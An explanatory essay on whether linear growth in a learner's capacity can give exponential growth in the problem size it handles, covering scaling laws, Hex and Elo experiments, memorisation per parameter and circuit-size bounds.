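# Whether linear growth in model capacity can yield exponential growth in the complexity a learner can handle

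## The question and the terms it depends on

A learner is a system that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. The most relevant learners here are neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Developers keep making them larger, and larger networks can solve larger problems. It is much less clear how fast the size of solvable problems grows with network size, and in particular whether adding capacity in equal steps could multiply that size at each step. Computation theory, experiments on trained networks and AI forecasting each bear on part of this question.

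Capacity means the resources a learner can use to store information and compute. It can be measured by the number of adjustable parameters, the bits of memory, or the length or breadth of the calculation. Problem size means the length or extent of one instance of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, the side length of a game board or the number of steps in a piece of work. The handled size of a learner with capacity N, written n*(N), is the largest problem size at which it still meets a fixed accuracy threshold, say 95%, when tested on larger and larger problems. A network that gets 97% of 20-digit additions right and 93% of 21-digit additions has a handled size of 20 digits. At a threshold of 50%, the same network's handled size would be larger.

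The question is then how handled size grows as a function of capacity. Four types of function come up repeatedly, and the table starts each at a handled size of 10 for one unit of capacity.

| Relation | n*(N) | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 × 2^(N − 1) | 10 | 20 | 80 | 1,280 |
| Linear | 10 × N | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Power-law, exponent 0.5 | 10 × √N | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 |
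| Logarithmic | 10 + 10 × log₂ N | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

If the relation is exponential, adding a fixed amount of capacity multiplies the size a learner can handle. If it is a power law, multiplying capacity multiplies that size by a factor that depends on the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, four times the capacity doubles the size. A linear relation is a power law with exponent 1. If the relation is logarithmic, multiplying capacity only adds to the size.

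Three of the four rows agree at N = 2, so an experiment that doubles capacity once cannot distinguish those three. The logarithmic row stays ahead of the square-root row until somewhere between N = 32 and N = 64. The differences become drastic at larger target sizes. To reach a size of 1,280, the exponential learner needs 8 units of capacity, the linear one 128, the square-root one 16,384, and the logarithmic one about 10^38.

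The notation doesn't specify how to measure complexity or whether n*(N) depends on the training method. The same learner may fall in a different row if complexity is the number of distinct situations a board can present instead of the length of its side. The symbol n*(N) can refer either to the best that any learner of capacity N could do or to what a particular training method achieves. Experiments usually measure what training achieves, while theorems usually concern the best case, so a theorem may show that a small network could solve a large problem without showing that training would find that network.

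### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, called parameters, come from training. In a language model, software first cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of values each layer holds per token.

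Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card.

A short formula relates these numbers in the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted the parameters in a standard layer of width d. The attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, has about 4d² parameters, and the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has about 8d². A network with L layers therefore has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. This count doubles when the depth doubles and quadruples when the width doubles.

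The formula does not work for Kimi K3. It gives 57 billion parameters, but the model stores 2.8 trillion because it uses a design called a mixture of experts. Nearly all its layers contain 896 alternative feed-forward blocks, called "experts", and the network selects 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. For such a model, "the number of parameters" is ambiguous unless one specifies stored or active parameters.

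Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage of real text, and the training program checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The program then computes which small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, makes all those changes at once and moves on to more text. The loss measures the error, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30.

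A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to a resource such as parameters, data or computation. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% when nothing else is in short supply. They also found that the network's shape had little effect on loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600 and a similar parameter count. Shape may matter more for handled size, because layers run one after another. The deeper network can carry out eight times as many successive layer steps on each token, and some problems may need them.

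A scaling law describes how error on a fixed test falls as capacity grows, whereas n*(N) is the problem size a learner of capacity N can handle at a fixed permitted error. Deriving one from the other also requires knowing how quickly accuracy falls as problems get larger.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) treats capacity and complexity as closely related but distinct. It considers an agent that updates an internal state with each new observation, and defines the agent's capacity, c, as the maximum amount of information that state can carry about everything observed so far. It then classifies environments by how the lowest achievable prediction error falls as capacity grows. An environment is "k-complex" if this error falls as 1/c^k. When k = 1, reducing the error to a tenth of its value requires ten times the capacity.

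The experiment used Rule 110, which updates a row of cells, each 0 or 1, by setting every cell's next value according to its own current value and those of its two neighbours. This simple rule can carry out any computation if the row is unlimited. The row in the experiment had 32 cells. The network observed 16 of them and had to predict their values between 1 and 16 steps ahead. For predictions further ahead, doubling the network's depth or width roughly halved the error.

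That is a power law for error at a fixed problem size. Finding the largest size each network can handle would require going back to the same runs and recording the longest horizon at which its error stayed under some limit. With only five horizons (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), the answer would be coarse. The unit of capacity also changes, from information retained in the definition to layers and values per layer in the trial. Kumar and colleagues expect a cleaner relation for agents that encode their history. Such changes of unit are common in discussions of capacity, and a result about one unit does not automatically carry over to another.

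### Stored parameters, working memory and compute

Parameters store what the model learned in training, and in ordinary use they do not change from one question to the next. Working memory holds the material of the current task. In a language model, it consists of the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once, and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model does not recompute them.

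In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi reports the AI researcher Karpathy's claim that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, retains only a "hazy recollection" of its training text but answers far more precisely about a document in its context window. Zvi doubts that compressing so many tokens into those parameters is as dramatic as it sounds, since most tokens carry little new information, but his doubt does not affect the difference in precision.

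The two kinds of memory can move in opposite directions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion stored parameters, up from 671 billion in its predecessor, V3.2. With a million tokens in context, V4-Pro needs a key-value cache only a tenth as large as V3.2's.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a model performs. Training compute is used once to make the model, and inference compute is used each time it answers. More inference compute can partly substitute for parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, achieves results comparable to the larger V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it can write out longer chains of reasoning first. It still trails on factual knowledge. Before either model was trained to reason this way, V4-Flash scored 30% on a test of short factual questions and V4-Pro scored 55%. Using "capacity" without saying whether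 it means parameters or compute would obscure this difference.

Training compute has a simple approximation. To process one token, a network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Over D training tokens the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

In a mixture of experts, N should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate the figure by a factor of about 33.

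The formula leaves out several kinds of computation, including converting tokens into numbers and computing attention between each token and earlier ones. These omissions are minor for large models with short contexts, but they can matter in other cases. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a paper on training very deep transformers, includes a narrow network with 63 layers and a width of 256. A detailed count of its operations gives 1.25 × 10^18, nearly three times the 6 × N × D estimate. Long contexts have a larger effect. By Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, a standard transformer of width 7,168 with a million tokens in context would use about twelve times as many operations on attention as on its parameters, which is why DeepSeek redesigned that part of the network.

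Compute grows with the product of N and D, so under a fixed budget, increasing one means reducing the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, places the best split where a little more compute would lower the loss equally whether it went to size or to data. That split has to be found by experiment, and estimates have changed. The results of Kaplan and colleagues implied that with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on far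 less data with about the same compute.

If data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so doubling the parameters takes four times the compute. A handled size that grows as the square root of parameters therefore grows only as the fourth root of training compute. Converting to compute weakens an exponential relation less, because each equal addition of parameters still multiplies handled size by the same factor, while the extra compute each addition needs grows only linearly.

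### Why forecasters care

So far AI progress has come with exponentially growing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities has risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that loss also falls slowly as compute grows, and that halving it takes a million times the compute on one of the best-known graphs of language-model scaling.

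If a logarithmic rule held indefinitely, very high levels of ability would require an implausible amount of hardware. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) adds about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would then take about 18 tenfold increases. One reader objected that the underlying curves have their shape by design, because people write tests to be hard for current models and stop publishing them once models pass. The author replied that success rates on individual tests form a simple symmetrical curve only when compute is on a logarithmic scale. That is a reasonable argument that the logarithmic scale is convenient, but it does not establish what an IQ of 1,000 would be, since no one has calibrated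 the IQ scale anywhere near that point. Handled size avoids this difficulty because a 1,000-digit sum is ten times as long as a 100-digit sum, whatever one thinks about intelligence.

An exponential n*(N) would change the forecast. Suppose a developer adds as many parameters each year as the first model had and increases the data in proportion, and each addition doubles handled size. After ten years, the model has 11 times the parameters, takes 121 times the compute to train, and has 1,024 times the handled size. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth in compute would instead multiply compute by nearly ten million. If handled size grew exponentially with parameters, a country or company without access to exponentially growing hardware could still reach very capable systems, and limits on chips, power or money would slow progress much less.

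Forecasters are most concerned with one end point, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The term owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 1997 definition, quoted in an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, he required an intellect that greatly outdoes the cleverest people in almost every area, including scientific originality, wisdom and social ability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) is slightly stricter and requires superiority in every significant cognitive domain.

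Both versions require breadth, but n*(N) is defined for only one family of problems at a time. For the same learner, it could grow exponentially for addition, linearly for planning and logarithmically for predicting the weather. Capacity also may not be the most important variable. Bostrom suggests that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, could matter more than advantages in processing power and memory. Such improvements would raise the whole n*(N) curve or change its shape without adding capacity.

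## How the measure of complexity changes the answer

A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, because each extra bit doubles the number of combinations. Ten bits give 1,024 states and twenty give about a million. If capacity means bits of memory and complexity means the number of distinguishable states, complexity grows exponentially with capacity. A home computer of the early 1980s with 64 kilobytes of memory had 2^524,288 possible states, a number with about 158,000 digits. The relation holds whatever the memory contains, even for a counter that runs through all 2^b of its states by adding 1 at every tick and solves no problem.

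Competence requires a correct response in each state, and the number of states doesn't show whether the responses are correct. Growth is exponential only because we count the memory's states, since the same memory grows linearly when measured in bits. With measures that do track competence, the choice of what to count can also make growth linear or exponential, but this is harder to notice.

### Hex on boards of different sizes

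*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used a small experiment to measure how the compute needed to master a game grows with the size of its board. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. The rules are the same at every board size, and draws cannot occur.

Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards with sides of 3 to 9 cells, using AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that starts from random play and learns only by playing itself. For each move, the network suggests candidates, a search looks ahead through a small tree of 64 positions, and training adjusts the network towards the better moves the search found. At each board size, Jones varied the network's depth and width and the length of training, then had saved versions of the networks play each other,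 with 1,024 games per pair. Jones measured absolute strength against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and the best networks matched it. Training a network to nearly perfect play on the largest board took just under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

Adding one cell to the side of the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about 7. The six steps from side 3 to side 9 therefore multiplied it by about 7^6, or roughly 118,000. Jones also rated every network against a single top player. Those data were noisier, and a fit to them gives a factor of nearly 10 per step, or about 800,000 over the whole range.

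Measured by side length, the board size a learner can handle grows only logarithmically with training compute, since adding one cell to the side takes seven times the compute. But a board of side n has n² cells, and each is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^(n²) positions. The true number is smaller because many of these arrangements cannot arise in play. The upper bound rises from 19,683 on the smallest board to about 4.4 × 10^38 on the largest, a factor of about 2 × 10^34, while compute rises 118,000-fold.

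Write S for the bound on positions. The side n equals the square root of log₃ S, so the compute for perfect play is proportional to

7^√(log₃ S).

Compute grows more slowly than any fixed power of the bound S. Going from a board of side 3 to side 4 multiplies the bound by 2,187 and compute by 7, so over that step compute grows roughly as the 0.25 power of the bound. Going from side 8 to side 9 also multiplies compute by 7, but it multiplies the bound by 129 million, so the power drops to about 0.10. If the factor of 7 persisted on larger boards, the power would keep falling towards zero.

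One can also count complete strategies. Each assigns a move to every position, so even with two candidate moves per position, S positions allow 2^S strategies.

| Measure of complexity | Side 3 | Side 9 | Growth of the handled amount with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length, n | 3 | 9 | Logarithmic |
| Cells, n² | 9 | 81 | As the square of the logarithm |
| Positions, at most 3^(n²) | 19,683 | 4.4 × 10^38 | Faster than any power, slower than exponential |
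| Strategies, two moves per position | 2^19,683 | 2^(4.4 × 10^38) | Faster than exponential |

All four rows describe the same networks, the same games and the same electricity cost. Someone could cite the top row to argue that returns on compute are poor, or the bottom row to argue that they are explosive.

The lower rows may not accurately measure what the networks learned. Jones tested for perfect play in actual games, so a network had to choose well only in the positions its games reached, which are a tiny fraction of the total. The positions are also far from separate problems. A network with about 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board, and it cannot store an answer for each of 10^38 positions. It must rely on regularities that apply to a great many positions, so crediting it with 10^38 solved problems counts each regularity many times.

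The result also depends on measuring capacity as training compute, with the search fixed at 64 positions. On the 9×9 board, ten times the training compute allowed a search about fifteen times smaller at the same playing strength, so moving work from training to play would change how much training compute appears necessary. The experiment also doesn't establish what happens on boards larger than 9×9. Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones tested well, and it would be unsurprising if the training compute needed grew exponentially with side length. On boards of arbitrary size, the game belongs to a class of search problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

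### Rating points and playing strength

The same ambiguity arises on a board of fixed size, where the measure is how well a network plays. Jones reported strength in Elo points, the rating system of competitive chess. Elo ratings are a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player i a positive strength γᵢ and predicts that player i's average score against player j, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, will be

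γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with twice the opponent's strength should score two thirds of the points. A player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ plus a constant, where γ is the player's strength, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten times the strength.

In Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points between random and perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that a rating that rises with the logarithm of a resource is equivalent to a playing strength that rises as a power of it. The exponent is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase divided by 400, which is 1.25 here.

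| Training compute | Elo gain | Bradley-Terry strength | Expected score against the starting player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,600 | 99.98% |

The three columns describe the same players, but Elo rises by equal amounts, strength grows by a constant factor, and the score is already close to its limit by the second row.

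The power differs between games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters, and found that strength grew as the 0.55 power of training compute in both. When compute was not the bottleneck, strength grew as the 0.88 power of the number of parameters in Connect Four and the 0.87 power in Pentago. With a compute exponent of 0.55, doubling the compute gives an expected score of 59% against the old version, compared with about 70% in Hex. They could not explain the gap but suggested that the games or the network shapes might be responsible. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in Checkers and Oware, strength followed a power law in parameters up to a point and then fell as networks got larger. The larger networks improved on late-game positions, which are unusually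 common in those two games, but got worse at the more important early ones.

None of these relations is exponential in capacity. Exponential growth appears when people plot progress against time, because developers have increased compute exponentially. Elo then rises linearly while strength rises exponentially. In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten showed that computer chess ratings had climbed almost linearly for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten used this to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten argued, exponential gains in the designer's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its designs, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly.

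Readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), Felten accepts that exponentiating the rating leaves its predictions unchanged, and that one can rescale any growing quantity to look linear or exponential. He defends Elo as the more natural choice for chess because officials adopted it long before any debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 points wide. That reasoning does not depend on his conclusion, but a convenient way of sorting human players into classes need not measure equal steps of ability, still less of intelligence.

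Bradley-Terry strength can be called natural for a different reason. The forum essay *General capability* (2026) notes that it has a true zero and meaningful ratios, like the Kelvin temperature scale and unlike Celsius. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone. The ratios apply only to winning, though. The best chess engines no longer lose to people, which would make them infinitely better at chess by this measure, and the essay says this is probably not what anyone means by "better". High-level games are decided by clear mistakes, so an engine that never makes one can have a perfect record without playing infinitely better moves.

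Some statements about growth still hold after a change of scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares a measure of ability with its own logarithm. If the measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and growth faster than exponential may also look modest after the conversion. But if the measure reaches infinity by a particular date, so does its logarithm, because logarithms have no maximum. Converting to a scale that has a maximum loses this property too. For example, a system's average time between failures could go to infinity on the day its accuracy reaches 100%, but a graph of its accuracy would show nothing unusual.

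### When a lead in compute stops mattering

The value of extra compute depends heavily on whether the measure has a maximum. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider two developers who start with the same effective training compute, C₀. Better chips and algorithms multiply both developers' effective compute by a factor a every year. One developer also increases its spending every year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. With the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues take from earlier research, a is about 3.8 and b is about 11.4.

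Let P(C) be the performance that a model reaches with compute C, and assume that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises. After t years the richer developer's lead is

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀).

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this lead shrinks to zero in the long run for every starting point and every pair of growth factors b > a > 1. Otherwise they call it "mighty".

Every metric with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same ceiling and the gap between them vanishes. Accuracy on a fixed test behaves this way, and so does the win rate against a fixed opponent. For example, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a larger computer has no visible advantage against human players.

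Metrics without an upper limit can go either way, and the boundary between them is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose first that P equals log C. The lead is then t × (log b − log a), which grows every year without end. If P equals log log C instead, taking the second logarithm turns the ratio between the two growing exponents into a constant, and the lead settles at

log(log b / log a),

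or about 0.6 with the growth factors above. If P grows more slowly still, the lead disappears, even though both scores go on rising for ever. The theorem puts this exactly: an unbounded metric is meek if and only if P(C) divided by log log C goes to zero as C grows. Very few metrics that grow without limit are that slow. Squaring the compute, say from 10^25 operations to 10^50, adds only 0.69 to log log C.

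The theorem also requires that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually only rises or only falls. This excludes curves that climb in bursts, such as one that is nearly flat except for steep steps of equal height, spaced ever further apart. Such a curve could grow more slowly on average than log log C, yet the full gap would reopen each time the richer developer reached a step before the poorer one. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

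These claims apply in the limit, and the lead on a meek metric can widen for years before it shrinks. They also assume that the poorer developer keeps benefiting from shared progress in chips and algorithms, which secrecy could slow.

For Hex, the theorems give different answers depending on whether the board can grow. On a fixed board, perfect play caps both the win rate and the Elo rating, so all these measures are meek. On the 9×9 board, about 2,000 Elo points separate random from perfect play, a 100,000-fold difference in strength. If the board can grow, the side length a learner can handle rises with log C and is mighty. If each extra cell of side length takes 7 times as much compute on boards of any size, a developer who triples spending every year would gain a little over half a cell on the other developer each year, indefinitely. Measured by the logarithm of the side length, the same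 lead would level off at a constant.

So the classification also depends on the choice of measure, as Fogelson and colleagues stress. They recommend choosing a measure based on what people value. An engineer who wants fewer errors in tasks of a fixed length will see the difference between the two developers' models shrink, while one who wants to delegate longer and longer tasks may see it grow.

### A test for claims of exponential growth

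The claim that a learner's abilities grow exponentially with its capacity is meaningful only if there is a reason to use that measure of ability other than the shape of the curve it produces. Side length is a reasonable measure for someone who wants to play on bigger boards, and expected score is reasonable for someone who has to beat a particular opponent. Many AI benchmarks have no such justification. Another forum essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, points out that a typical benchmark is a collection of tasks scored by the fraction completed, and that the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. A 20-point gain may reflect a broad advance or one new skill that applies to many similar questions. The essay advises readers to "check the units first" and, where the units are arbitrary, to use the scores only for ranking.

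Even with a well-chosen measure, the shape of the curve depends on the data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to measurements that the evaluation group METR had presented as exponential growth, and their fit put the start of the slowdown in the past. They offer this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile and do not make their own forecast. An exponential and the early part of an S-curve can be hard to tell apart, so a claim of exponential growth should also state the range over which it has been measured.

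A forecast must also state its target in the same units as the curve. Suppose the target is perfect play on a 19×19 Hex board, a popular size among human players. Measured by side length, that is ten cells beyond Jones's largest board. Measured by positions, it is up to 1.7 × 10^172, compared with up to 4.4 × 10^38 for Jones's board. Counting positions makes the returns on compute look much better, but it also moves the target correspondingly further away. If each extra cell of side length continued to multiply the training compute by 7, reaching the target would take 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much compute under either measure.

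Superintelligence is much harder to locate on such a scale. Bostrom's definitions place it above the best humans but don't specify how far above. *General capability* points out that an AI could be 100 or 1,000 times better than the average expert on some scale and still be far from superhuman, because the best humans may be even further above the average. As an example, it asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. Anyone who argues from an exponential curve to superintelligence would have to specify what score in physics corresponds to outdoing Einstein, and set an equivalent score for the other fields the definitions cover.

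## Storing facts and learning rules

For some tasks, simple counting limits growth in the size of problem a network can handle. A network with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible settings. With the architecture fixed, each setting determines the network's answer to every input, so the network can represent at most 2^(Pb) different functions, however long it trains.

Now let the task be to recall K yes/no facts with no pattern among them, such as the results of K coin flips. There are 2^K possible lists of results. A network that can learn whichever list comes up needs a separate setting for each one, because a single setting cannot produce two different lists. So 2^(Pb) must be at least 2^K, which means

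P × b ≥ K.

Storing K bits of patternless facts takes at least K bits of capacity. N such facts, each with T equally likely values, contain N × log₂ T bits, so facts with more possible values need more capacity. A birthday, for example, contains about 8.5 bits.

If the network is allowed some errors, the number of facts it can store still grows at most linearly with capacity, and only the constant changes. To recall 95% of the coin flips, a network needs at least 0.71 bits per flip instead of 1, because one setting of the network can serve for every list that differs from its answers in at most 5% of places.

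The argument holds only if nobody knows the list in advance. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) note in *Physics of Language Models* that a designer who already had the data could write it into the architecture, and the network would then need no trainable parameters.

### How much trained networks store

The counting limit allows a 16-bit parameter to hold at most 16 bits of facts. To measure how much trained networks hold, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of imaginary people. Each person had one of 160 million possible names and a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The details other than the name came to 47.6 bits per person. The program chose among 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the same facts appeared many times in training but rarely in the same words.

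The networks followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li used each network's loss on the names and attributes alone to calculate how many bits it had stored. For instance, a network has stored about 8 bits if it assigns all its probability to a person's correct employer, out of 263 possible ones, and none if it gives every employer equal probability.

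After 1,000 exposures to each fact, storage peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter, whatever the network's depth or width, and no network exceeded 2.3. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits, so they would fill roughly 260 million parameters. With only 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

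The number of facts a network can store appears to depend on its total parameters, including those that are inactive for a given token. A mixture-of-experts network with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary one, although it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Data quality mattered much more. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, storage of useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the start of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a page's source, reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

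In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used data with no structure. Each training example was a string of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 704 bits. A trained network's probabilities can be used to compress the string, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. The researchers trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more strings until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising.

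Storage plateaued at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, and one with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters doubled the memory used but raised the average only 9%, to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best setting of the parameters.

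Measurements from 2026 gave different values for the number of bits stored per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on its own family of transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, but storage still grew almost linearly across six network widths. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a finished model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) used the biographies again and trained networks at five levels of numerical precision, the lowest allowing each parameter only three values. Every network received 2.25 bits of facts per parameter. A three-valued parameter can hold at most 1.58 bits, so no network at that precision could store all the facts.

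The constant therefore depends on the network, the data and the training, so estimates of a model's knowledge from its size should allow for a severalfold range. The linear relation has held up much better. It also fits the large gap on short factual questions between DeepSeek's V4-Flash and the much bigger V4-Pro.

Storage that grows linearly with parameters may still be enough for much recorded knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Storing more obscure facts requires a much larger model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

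### Most functions have no shortcut

The number of facts in a task can grow much faster than the size of its problems. A Boolean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns a 0 or 1. It has 2^n possible input combinations, so specifying an arbitrary function takes 2^n separate yes/no facts, and there are 2^(2^n) such functions.

A circuit computes a Boolean function with gates, each of which performs a simple operation such as AND or OR on one or two bits. Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) led to the theorem that almost all functions of n inputs need on the order of 2^n/n gates.

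The proof is another count, which Beame and Sabharwal (2004) set out in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*. To describe a circuit of S gates, one specifies each gate's operation and where its inputs come from. Different numberings of the gates describe the same circuit, so one divides by the number of possible numberings. This leaves fewer than (6e²S)^(S+1) circuits, where e is about 2.72. For these to cover even a small fixed fraction ε of all functions, S must satisfy

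(S + 1) × (5.5 + log₂ S) ≥ 2^n − log₂(1/ε).

When S is close to 2^n/n, its logarithm is close to n, so the left side is roughly S × n. There are not enough smaller circuits to compute every function. A later theorem by Lupanov shows that every function has a circuit of about this size.

By this formula, a typical function of 20 inputs needs about 52,000 gates, and one of 40 inputs needs about 27 billion. Each extra input nearly doubles the size of the circuit, so the number of inputs a circuit can handle grows only logarithmically with its number of gates.

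More flexible components don't help. *Quantum Analog of Shannon's Lower Bound Theorem* (Basu and Parida, 2023) allows quantum gates with a continuous range of settings, so even a small circuit has infinitely many versions. It proves that circuits with n inputs and fewer than a fixed multiple of 2^n/n gates can still together compute at most 2^(2^(n−1)) Boolean functions. For ten inputs, that is one in 2^512 of all Boolean functions.

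Allowing some wrong answers doesn't reduce the required circuit size much either. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) extends the argument to circuits that only need to agree with the function on most inputs. The required size becomes proportional to γ²2^n / log(γ²2^n), where γ is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. At 95% accuracy γ² is 0.81, so the required size still grows exponentially with n.

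"Almost all functions" here means almost all possible tables of answers, and nearly all such tables look random. The functions people want to compute are far from a random sample of them.

### When a rule replaces the table

Addition is one of the exceptions. A table of sums for every pair of 20-digit numbers would have 10^40 entries. If the sums had no pattern, a model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need more than 10^41 parameters to hold them. A child who learns the 100 sums of single digits and the procedure for carrying can work out any sum in the table, and the same procedure works for 20,000 digits. Addition also needs relatively few gates in a circuit. Adding two 20-digit binary numbers, which have 40 input bits in total, takes fewer than 100 gates, while a typical function of 40 input bits takes 27 billion.

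Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, measures this difference. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the right answers. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant. No general method can calculate it, but any successful compression gives an upper bound.

Let D(n) be the description length of the correct answers to all problems up to size n. A learner cannot answer all of these problems correctly if D(n) exceeds its capacity in bits plus a constant for whatever its designers built in. The growth of D(n) therefore limits how fast the problem size a learner can handle grows with its capacity.

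| Description length D(n) | Example | Best possible handled size |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Adding numbers of n digits | Unlimited, once the rule fits |
| Grows as log n | A timer that must ring after exactly n ticks | Exponential in capacity |
| Grows as n | n unrelated yes/no facts | Linear |
| Grows as n² | A yes/no fact about every pair of n people | Square root |
| Grows as 2^n | An arbitrary Boolean function of n inputs | Logarithmic |

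A small capacity can cover large problems when the description of the answers grows slowly or not at all as the problems get larger. The program for a timer that counts to n has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits for most values of n, so one more bit lets it count twice as far. The rule for addition stays the same length however long the numbers are, so description length sets no limit on problem size and permits growth even faster than exponential.

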